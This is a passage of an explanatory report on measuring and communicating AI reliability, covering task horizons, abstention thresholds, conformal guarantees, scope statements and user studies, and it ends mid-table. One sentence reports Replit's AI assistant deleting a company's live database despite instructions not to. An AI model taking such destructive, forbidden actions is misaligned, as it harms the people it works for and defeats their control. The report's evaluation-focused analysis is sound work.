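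These tasks are no longer hard enough to show the limits of newer models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR added much longer tasks for its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

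### From test tasks to real work

Even a precisely measured horizon would apply only to tasks like those in the test. METR's original tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be graded automatically, which is less true of much office work. METR also compares agents with people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the project well would often need less time.

How long a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for an AI system, even on METR's own tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, it rose steadily with length. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to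 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An office also can't expect an agent to do much better on its 5-minute tasks than on its 25-minute ones.

The type of task can matter more than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

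Tasks that call for judgement are harder still. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

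Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. Naam extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale for the best models in September 2026. This was 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data on its own work, and 177 times the figure of about 9 minutes for Google.

These ratios need careful interpretation because the 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from other benchmarks, not measured by METR. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If more than one in five tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. But the direction of the gap is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

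### Choosing a figure for the decision

When a person checks every result, an agent can be useful even if it often fails. Suppose a task takes a person 4 hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 30 minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time, the person spends an average of 30 minutes checking and 2 hours redoing failed work, which saves an hour and a half. In general, the agent saves time if

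success rate > checking time / time to do the task

In this example, a success rate of only 12.5% is enough to break even. The ordinary success rate and the 50% horizon are therefore suitable for supervised help, and pass@k is suitable if the person can easily test several attempts. The calculation assumes that the person notices every failure and that a failed attempt does no damage. The first assumption is optimistic because people tend to accept confident wrong answers.

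Unattended work needs pass^k, measured on the user's own tasks and with real users' wording. An agent that completes a nightly job 99% of the time has only a 74% chance of completing it 30 nights in a row, if failures are independent. For long jobs, even the 80% horizon is too lenient for most purposes, since it allows one failure in five. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use. The agent could also pass doubtful tasks to a person, but this works only if its confidence is higher on tasks it will complete than on tasks it will fail. Agents' forecasts of their own success have often distinguished poorly between the two.

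None of these figures is suitable for rare but severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. Their safety score might not reveal such a risk. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where severe violations have a weight of 1 and minor ones 0.25. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of them.

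Severe failures need to be counted separately, and testing can rule them out only to a limited extent. By the rule of three, showing that a disaster happens in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 attempts without one. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate that no practical number of trial runs could confirm for an agent. It is more practical to limit the damage an agent can do, for example by having it work on a copy of the database or requiring a person to approve large payments.

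## How a system's limits of competence are found and stated

A success rate applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. The office in the invoice example has figures for typed and handwritten invoices, but not for photographed receipts in Hungarian or for judging whether an invoice is genuine. The system may well answer in those cases, and its answer will look like any other. The office therefore needs ways to recognise the cases its figures don't cover, and a way to tell its staff about them.

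### Three reasons a system can't judge a case

Sometimes a system lacks the information it needs to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Testers look for this weakness by removing something essential from an answerable question. *AbstentionBench* removes all the context before the final question in mathematics and science problems. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes a finer comparison by deleting a single example from a solvable language puzzle. A system that answers the complete and incomplete versions with the same confidence isn't responding to what is missing. In everyday use, simple rules catch some of these cases. A program can reject a scan with no total, or one marked "page 1 of 2" that has no second page.

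Other cases come with complete information but are unlike any in the tests. The system may still get them right, but there is no evidence that it will. The office can detect such cases by comparing each new one with those it has graded, using either rules (language, type of document) or a numerical score. Testers can also try to find out in advance how a system behaves near the limits of its knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist and reports that their behaviour on these reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real concepts.

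The third reason is that there is no outcome to check the system's judgement against. People have no agreed answer to which of two logos is better. An invoice is either fraudulent or not, but an office that has caught two frauds in ten years has too few cases to measure how often a system detects them, and doesn't know how many other fraudulent invoices it paid. People can spot this problem before testing by asking what record would show that an answer was wrong, who would make it, and when. Another sign is that qualified graders working separately often disagree. The limit can be temporary, since the office would have outcomes to test against if auditors investigated a large random sample of invoices.

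The remedy depends on the reason for the limit. Someone can supply the dog's weight or grade a sample of Hungarian receipts. A better model would not help with the missing weight or the missing fraud records. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that some real questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size or reasoning ability.

### When to decline a single case

A system abstains when it declines to answer or passes the case to a person. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining earns nothing, the usual rule is that the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above k / (1 + k), or 75% for k = 3. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow.

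k should depend on the consequences of right and wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues point out in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit. If a right entry saves the office $2 of a clerk's time and a wrong one costs it $6, k is 3. The system gets 97.5% of typed invoices right and 70% of handwritten ones, so it should enter the typed invoices and leave the handwritten ones to a clerk. In the test sample, this policy would have scored 156 − 3 × 4 = 144 points, compared with 184 − 3 × 16 = 136 if the system had entered everything.

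If a mistake cost only $4, k would be 2 and the threshold would be 67%. Entering everything would then score slightly better, 152 points to 148. The office can't be certain of either decision yet, because the interval for handwritten invoices (55% to 82%) contains both thresholds.

The rule also needs a probability for each case. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) argues that a scoring rule rewards a model for abstaining at the right time but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its chance of success accurately.

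### Leaving the decision to the model

The easiest approach is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried this with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it has more than a 99% chance of being right. The models hardly abstained more often as the penalty rose. Telling them to base the decision on their stated confidence made almost no difference.

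Kalai and colleagues got a somewhat better result with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. All four abstained more often at higher thresholds. But at the 75% and 90% thresholds, each scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, which may explain why only one found a clear response to the threshold.

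A model can abstain more often without applying the confidence threshold it was given. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, they declined to answer 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the abstention rate, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The explicit option to abstain affected the models' responses, while the threshold had almost no effect.

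The threshold had almost no effect on the models' choices, even when they didn't have to estimate their own chance of being right. In a further test, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means a model follows the rule exactly and 0 means the threshold has no effect on its choices, the average score was 0.04.

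Larger models can be sensitive to wording too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had no significant effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. But with 13 of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. Training may eventually help, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on varying thresholds in an earlier attempt, its rate of false answers stayed about the same at every threshold.

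A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Wang and colleagues did this with ten models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On a scale where declining every question scores 0, the models had scored between −0.86 and −0.52 when they made their own decisions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The external rule improved every model's score, to between −0.46 and just under 0. The scores stayed below 0 because the models' stated confidence was far too high for the rule to work properly.

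Recalibrating the confidence before applying a threshold should help, as long as the graded questions resemble the new ones. Moon recalibrated confidence on one collection of trivia questions, then applied an external threshold to it on another. At the 75% threshold, this method did worse than offering the models the words "I abstain".

### The risk–coverage curve

Any threshold trades fewer errors for fewer answers. Two quantities describe the trade:

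coverage = answers given / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The system from the earlier example gave 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 15 were wrong, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 16 were wrong. If it gives only the answers at 90% confidence, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 25%. If it gives all its answers, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 31%. If confidence had no relation to correctness, the curve would be flat at about 31%, because a random selection of answers has about the same error rate as the full set.

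A common summary is the area under the curve, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes as

AURC = (1/N) × Σ R_i, summed over i from 1 to N

where R_i is the error rate among the i answers with the highest confidence. Lower is better. The area combines accuracy with discrimination, so a model can improve its score just by knowing more.

Gemini 3 Pro's results in Kalai and colleagues' later paper give an example of this trade. Without a stated penalty, the model got 71% of the questions right. The researchers then had it answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Accuracy fell to 61%, which would lower its score on an ordinary leaderboard. But the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, rose from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to 9%. Coverage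 fell from about 99% to 70%, and selective risk from 28% to 13%.

Declining the least confident answers doesn't always help. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested six models with a confidence score based on how strongly the evidence supported or contradicted each claim. They conclude that abstention often halves the error rate. But when the least confident fifth of the answers was dropped (80% coverage), the effect depended on the task. On scientific claims, the error rate fell from about 60% to 50%. On biomedical questions, it rose slightly for all six models, for example from 51.5% to 56% with GPT-4o mini, because this removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

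Error rates are therefore hard to interpret without coverage. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) compares two models with 85% accuracy, one that abstains on 5% of problems and one that abstains on 40%. It recommends reporting both accuracy and abstention rate for each class of problem. It also recommends counting safety refusals separately, because a model that won't explain how to make a poison isn't showing that it recognises the limits of its knowledge.

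### What conformal methods guarantee

The office may want to promise that, say, no more than 10% of the system's entries are wrong. A point on the curve isn't enough for such a promise, because the curve comes from a limited sample. Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that allows for this. The version called conformal risk control, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* describes it, takes three steps:

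1. Grade a sample of answers and record the system's uncertainty score for each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the answers that pass and the errors among them, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
3. Choose the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the upper limit within the error budget.

The limit in the second step is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate at which a result at least this good would still occur with some small probability, such as 5%.

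For example, the office could treat handwriting as the uncertainty score in the invoice sample. The system made 16 mistakes on the 200 invoices, an error rate of 8%. The upper limit on that rate is about 12%, so the system can't enter every invoice under a 10% error budget. It made four mistakes on the 160 typed invoices, where the upper limit is 5.6%, so it can enter those. Even if the system made no mistakes, the office would need at least 29 graded entries to support a 10% budget, so no threshold can qualify on a smaller sample.

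The method works with any model and any uncertainty score. A poor score reduces coverage, but the guarantee still holds. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that also guarantees how often the model will answer. Its guarantee of correctness improves only if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

However, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate over all answered cases, not to any particular invoice or group of invoices. If the office allowed an error rate of 15%, it could let the system enter every invoice, and 30% of the handwritten entries would still be wrong.

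It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the graded ones. For the building company whose invoices are half handwritten, the error rate would be about 16%, above the promised 15%, although the system hasn't changed. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* tested such shifts with multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups changed, the standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting a separate threshold for each group, within a hierarchy of subjects and difficulty levels, removed these failures for two models on one benchmark, in 500 trials. But the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of the two models declined every question, and the other still exceeded the limit in some groups.

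The same problem arises if the questions stay the same but the way the model is run changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) notes that a guarantee established under one configuration doesn't carry over to another, because the change alters the scores the threshold depends on. After such a change, the threshold therefore needs to be set again using newly graded answers, as does a recalibration curve.

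### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A system's confidence may be high on a case unlike anything it has seen, so some systems add a separate score for familiarity. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used a system that classifies photographs of skin lesions and gives each a melanoma score and a reliability score, both from 0 to 100. To compute the reliability score, the software compares the classifier's activations for the new image with those for the most similar training images, layer by layer. The score is high if the activations are consistently similar. One image in the study had a melanoma score of 98, which someone who saw only that score would take for a nearly certain case of melanoma, but its reliability score was 11.

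The office could build a simpler version from its own graded invoices. It would represent each invoice as a list of numbers describing its layout, language and legibility. It would then measure the distance from a new invoice to, say, the tenth most similar graded one, and send the new invoice to a clerk if that distance is larger than it is for 95% of the graded invoices. This doesn't require the model's training data, which developers of large language models rarely publish. However, about 5% of ordinary invoices would also go to the clerk.

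These scores measure resemblance rather than correctness. An invoice in an odd typeface may be easy to read, while a familiar form may contain an ambiguous digit. The choice of features also matters, since a score based only on layout will miss a change of language. A forged invoice that copies a real supplier's design will look very familiar.

### How often models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the model's information may be out of date, the answer depends on personal views, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues counted any response that avoided a definite answer as abstention, including one that pointed out the problem or asked for clarification.

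The 20 models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, usually recognised questions whose answer nobody knows, but struggled with the other kinds. They almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models given extra reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science. An automatic judge made these assessments, and its labels matched human ones 88% of the time.

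The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. Two later studies found the same. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, although their answers often don't. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning made models better at noticing missing information and at abstaining, but they still noticed it more often than they abstained. Developers might therefore be able to check a model's reasoning separately and catch problems that aren't apparent from its final answer.

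The models in *AbstentionBench* are old by now. For newer ones, the most current figures come from a benchmark that penalises wrong answers, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced for the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It asks thousands of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't look anything up, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. The net score is

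100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

which corresponds to k = 1 and a threshold of 50%. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth.

Scores have risen a great deal since. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and gets 79% of the questions right. The difference implies that it gets about 12% wrong, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Its high score comes mostly from getting more questions right. For a user with k = 3, its score would be about 79 − 3 × 12 = 43.

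Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. The very small LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest, at 8%. A low rate therefore means that a model usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows.

Models can also abstain too much. *Know2Guess* (2026) includes both questions that a model should answer and questions that it should decline. Qwen3 8B declined all the questions it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. The newer Qwen3.5 9B declined 92% of the questions it should have and only 6% of those it should have answered, while Llama 3 8B declined just 11% of the questions it should have. Qwen3 8B would have ranked first on a benchmark made up entirely of unanswerable questions.

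### What a scope statement contains

Abstention deals with cases one at a time. A scope statement covers whole kinds of task, so that people know before they start whether to use the system at all. It lists the tasks someone has tested, with success rates, the known weak spots and the matters the system can't judge. It also gives the conditions of the test, the date and version, and what to do when the system isn't suitable. A statement for the invoice reader might look like this:

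| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tested task | Copies ten fields from suppliers' invoices into the accounts. Got all ten right on 184 of 200 invoices (92%; 95% interval 87% to 95%). |
| Typed invoices | 97.5% right (94% to 99%) |
| Known weak spot | Handwriting: 70% right (55% to 82%) |
| Not tested | Credit notes, receipts, and invoices in languages other than English |
| Cannot judge | Whether an invoice is fraudulent, whether the goods arrived, or whether the price is the agreed one. An entry in the accounts is not an approval to pay. |
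| Conditions | Random sample of invoices received March to May 2026. A clerk graded the entries from the originals. |
| Version | Model version and instructions in use on 1 June 2026. Repeat the test if either changes. |
| What to do instead | Enter handwritten and untested documents by hand. If a supplier's bank details have changed, phone the supplier on the number already on file. |

The list includes fraud because staff could easily assume the system detects it. A forged invoice and a real one can contain the same ten fields, and the system will copy both correctly. The measure in the first row counts a correctly copied forgery as a success. The page doesn't show whether the supplier sent the invoice, and the office has too few confirmed frauds to test whether the system could detect them. Such a list can never be complete, so it should contain the matters that users are most likely to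 assume the system covers.

The usual notice that "AI can make mistakes" is true of a system that is wrong 3% of the time and of one that is wrong 30% of the time, and it applies equally to typed invoices, handwritten ones and forgeries. A clerk who takes it seriously has to check every invoice or choose some to check at random. With the scope statement, by contrast, the clerk knows which invoices to enter by hand and which question to settle by phone. Experiments are needed to find out whether people act on such details.

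### Why the statement should come from tests

The rates and weak spots in a scope statement should come from graded results rather than from asking the system what it can't do. A model generates a description of its limits the same way it generates a stated confidence, so the description can be wrong for the same reasons. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted that it would solve twice as many programming tasks as it did, and a general description of its programming ability would be no more reliable. Such a description may also repeat what the training text contained about earlier models, or agree with whatever the user seems to expect.

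Tests cover only what someone thought to test, and people are poor at guessing which tasks an AI system will do badly. A model's own account of its weaknesses can suggest what else to test. If the invoice reader reports that it may confuse handwritten 1s and 7s, the office can grade 50 invoices that contain them and put the result in the statement. If staff can ask the system about its limits in a chat, the developer can have it repeat the tested statement instead of composing a new one.

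### What developers publish and what EU law requires

Developers have written down how their models should handle uncertainty. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. This order implies that a model should sometimes decline to answer, but it sets no confidence threshold for answering, because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than none. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Both documents describe intended behaviour, so people need results like those from *AA-Omniscience* to find out how closely a model follows them.

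Model cards come closer to a scope statement. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short documents that list a model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, test results for different groups and conditions, and caveats. But *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 17.4% of the model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had the section on bias, risks and limitations filled in. OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers publish longer system cards with their major models. These report many tests of a general-purpose model under the developer's conditions, so the office would still have to test its own invoice reader.

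The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary invoice reader would normally not qualify. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that cover its intended purpose, its capabilities and limitations, its tested level of accuracy, known circumstances that could affect it, and the measures for human oversight. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, though the Act sets no minimum percentage. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions, along with the metrics used to calculate them.

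Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Providers can check the amended text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

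## How people respond to accuracy figures and stated limits

The EU's rules for high-risk systems and the scope statement for the invoice reader both depend on the assumption that people will use a system better if they know how accurate it is and where it fails. Researchers have tested this assumption with overall accuracy figures, confidence displays, general warnings and notices about particular weaknesses.

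The results are easier to judge by comparing how often people accept a system's right answers with how often they accept its wrong ones. An intervention has improved people's judgement if it widens the gap between these rates. If both rates fall by the same amount, over-reliance has fallen only because people have become more suspicious of all the system's answers. An experiment that measures only trust can't distinguish between these outcomes.

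### An overall accuracy figure

People can know that a system is fairly accurate and still benefit little from its advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people up to 16 puzzles each, which involved choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The screen showed that the AI system had been right about 76% of the time. Participants first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and could change their own, and finally saw an explanation and could change it again. Their pay depended on how many puzzles they got right.

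Participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the system's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. They could have reached about 76% by accepting every answer, if the system was as accurate on these puzzles as the screen suggested. The explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not improve their answers.

Part of the problem may be that participants overestimated themselves. Their confidence in their first answers averaged 3.66 out of 5, although 63% of those answers were wrong. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. A figure of 76% is useful only to someone who compares it with their own success rate, which these participants seem to have overestimated. But all 27 people saw the same figure, so the experiment can't show whether it had any effect.

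*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports an experiment comparing several kinds of information about a model's performance. According to Poelitz and colleagues' summary, the model's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers were right, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. Ventura and colleagues also conclude from earlier studies that observed accuracy often influences people more than stated accuracy and confidence. A published accuracy figure may therefore matter most before people have any experience of the system.

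People reasonably judge a system by their experience with it, but a few cases are weak evidence of how reliable it is. If a system is right 92% of the time, about 43% of its users will see no mistakes in their first ten cases, and about 19% will see two or more. The first group may conclude that the system is nearly perfect, and the second that it fails at least one time in five. A success rate from 200 graded cases is better evidence, unless the user's cases differ in kind from those. Users also cannot learn from experience unless they find out which answers were wrong.

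### Confidence shown with each answer

People can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which answers to reject, but a confidence figure for each answer might help them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such confidence figures in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong, including a medical answer that gave a starting dose five times too high.

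Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons with wording that expressed high or low confidence. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Right answers got an average rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so people could hardly tell them apart. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence 3.62. Displayed confidence and correctness therefore had similarly small effects on the ratings. People were more sceptical of the medical answers, but no more sceptical of the wrong ones than of the right ones.

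The researchers varied confidence independently of correctness, so the indicators contained no information about whether an answer was right. An accurate indicator might help, though these results suggest the gain would be modest. If every right answer had shown high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, adding the two effects would give a difference of about 0.3 points. That corresponds to a rise in AUROC from roughly 0.55 to 0.59. People might give more weight to an indicator that had proved reliable over many answers, but these participants saw only one.

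After the first ratings, the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, and the differences between indicators disappeared. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate, so this result is weak evidence against confidence indicators, which are meant for people who don't know yet.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users and found that they disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, which would make a further check seem unnecessary.

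Some parts of a longer answer may be less reliable than others, and a single figure can hide which ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail with 192 US participants, 48 in each group. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of an AI system that was wrong on four of them. Participants could also open links and search the web.

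One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for or against it, each with its own percentage. For the fourth, the interface coloured individual words according to how uncertain the model had been when it generated them. These are the researchers' statistical estimates:

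| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted when AI was right | Accepted when AI was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Colouring the words raised overall acceptance from 67.4% to 73.0%. Acceptance rose by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers, so people relied on the system more without becoming more selective. Marking some words as uncertain may have made the others look more reliable. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

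The diagram did seem to help people avoid some unnecessary web searches, though it didn't make their answers more accurate. People who saw it searched for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without uncertainty information. They searched for about 34% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right.

These results don't show that all uncertainty displays are useless. The researchers deliberately used typical uncertainty estimates rather than selecting good ones, and language models are often overconfident. Each display also used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the quality of the estimates may explain some of the differences between groups.

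Cohen and colleagues found signs that people may not make full use of informative probabilities. In a second experiment with the visual puzzles, they divided 100 people into five groups of 20. The AI system was right on six of each person's ten puzzles. The group without AI solved 24.6% of its puzzles, and the four groups that saw the system's answers solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that also saw the system's probability for every option did best, but the differences between the AI groups could be due to chance.

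The researchers then applied a simple rule to the responses of the people who had seen the probabilities. If the system's first choice was far enough ahead of its second, the rule used the system's answer, and otherwise it kept the person's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers devised the rule afterwards, so it might do less well on new puzzles. Still, the probabilities seem to have contained useful information that people did not act on.

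Written explanations helped people answer logic questions from a law school admission test much more than probabilities did. In a third experiment with 80 people, participants got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's answers, 47.0% when they also saw probabilities and 72.5% when they also saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5, well above the AI's own accuracy of 60%. People with explanations accepted 89% of the AI's right answers and replaced 48% of its wrong ones with the right answer.

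People may be able to find a flaw in a written argument, but a probability gives them nothing to examine. However, explanations did not help in this way on the visual puzzles, and each group had only 20 people. In other studies, explanations alone have made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with wrong AI answers.

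### General warnings

The easiest intervention for a company is a notice that AI can make mistakes, but the evidence that it works is weak. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues found that interventions focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims.

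In an experiment with 400 people, using law school admission questions and numerical estimates, Bo and colleagues tested three measures: a standing disclaimer, highlighting parts of the AI's advice, and removing the direct answer so that people had to work it out from the rest of the advice. Zhou and colleagues write in their 2026 paper on health warnings that such measures can reduce over-reliance, with effects that vary between tasks and users. But people who reject more answers of every kind will also over-rely less, so a drop in over-reliance alone doesn't show better judgement.

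Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller information about risks works better than the usual notice. Of their 500 US participants, 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" below a chatbot's replies. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a bad reply to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Some read about the risks of language models in general, and others about risks specific to health. Some also read about how the models work. All 500 participants then looked at the same five conversations about health.

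The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, or by 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, while the explanations of how models work had no clear additional effect. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health information. Confidence averaged 3.85 among people who read the cards and 3.97 among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

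Participants' comments suggest a reason. Many wrote that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some concluded that AI can't be trusted at all. Others, including one who said they paid for ChatGPT, doubted that the examples applied to them.

People can be confident in poor decisions, however, so lower confidence can be an improvement. In the group that saw only the usual notice, people who did worst on a two-question test of AI knowledge trusted chatbots the most and were surest about when to use them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people. Among people who knew more about AI, those who saw the cards were more confident.

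People also seem to have applied the information selectively. The cards reduced their preference for chatbots over web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but not for emotional companionship or lifestyle advice. The experiment didn't test whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, so it can't show whether these changes led to better decisions.

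### Naming the system's weak spots

A more specific notice states how accurate a system is on a particular kind of case. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such notices with 225 people in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). The study used three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked without AI, a second saw an AI system's answers, and a third also saw notices about the system's weak spots. Both AI groups read that the system was 90% accurate.

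Each person judged 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI's answers to control its mistakes. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one weak category and one of five from another. On the ten items from the weak categories, the third group saw a notice such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The AI's real accuracy across the 30 items was 73%, not 90%.

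| Task | Weak categories | Overall accuracy with notices | Effect on the weak categories |
|---|---|---|---|
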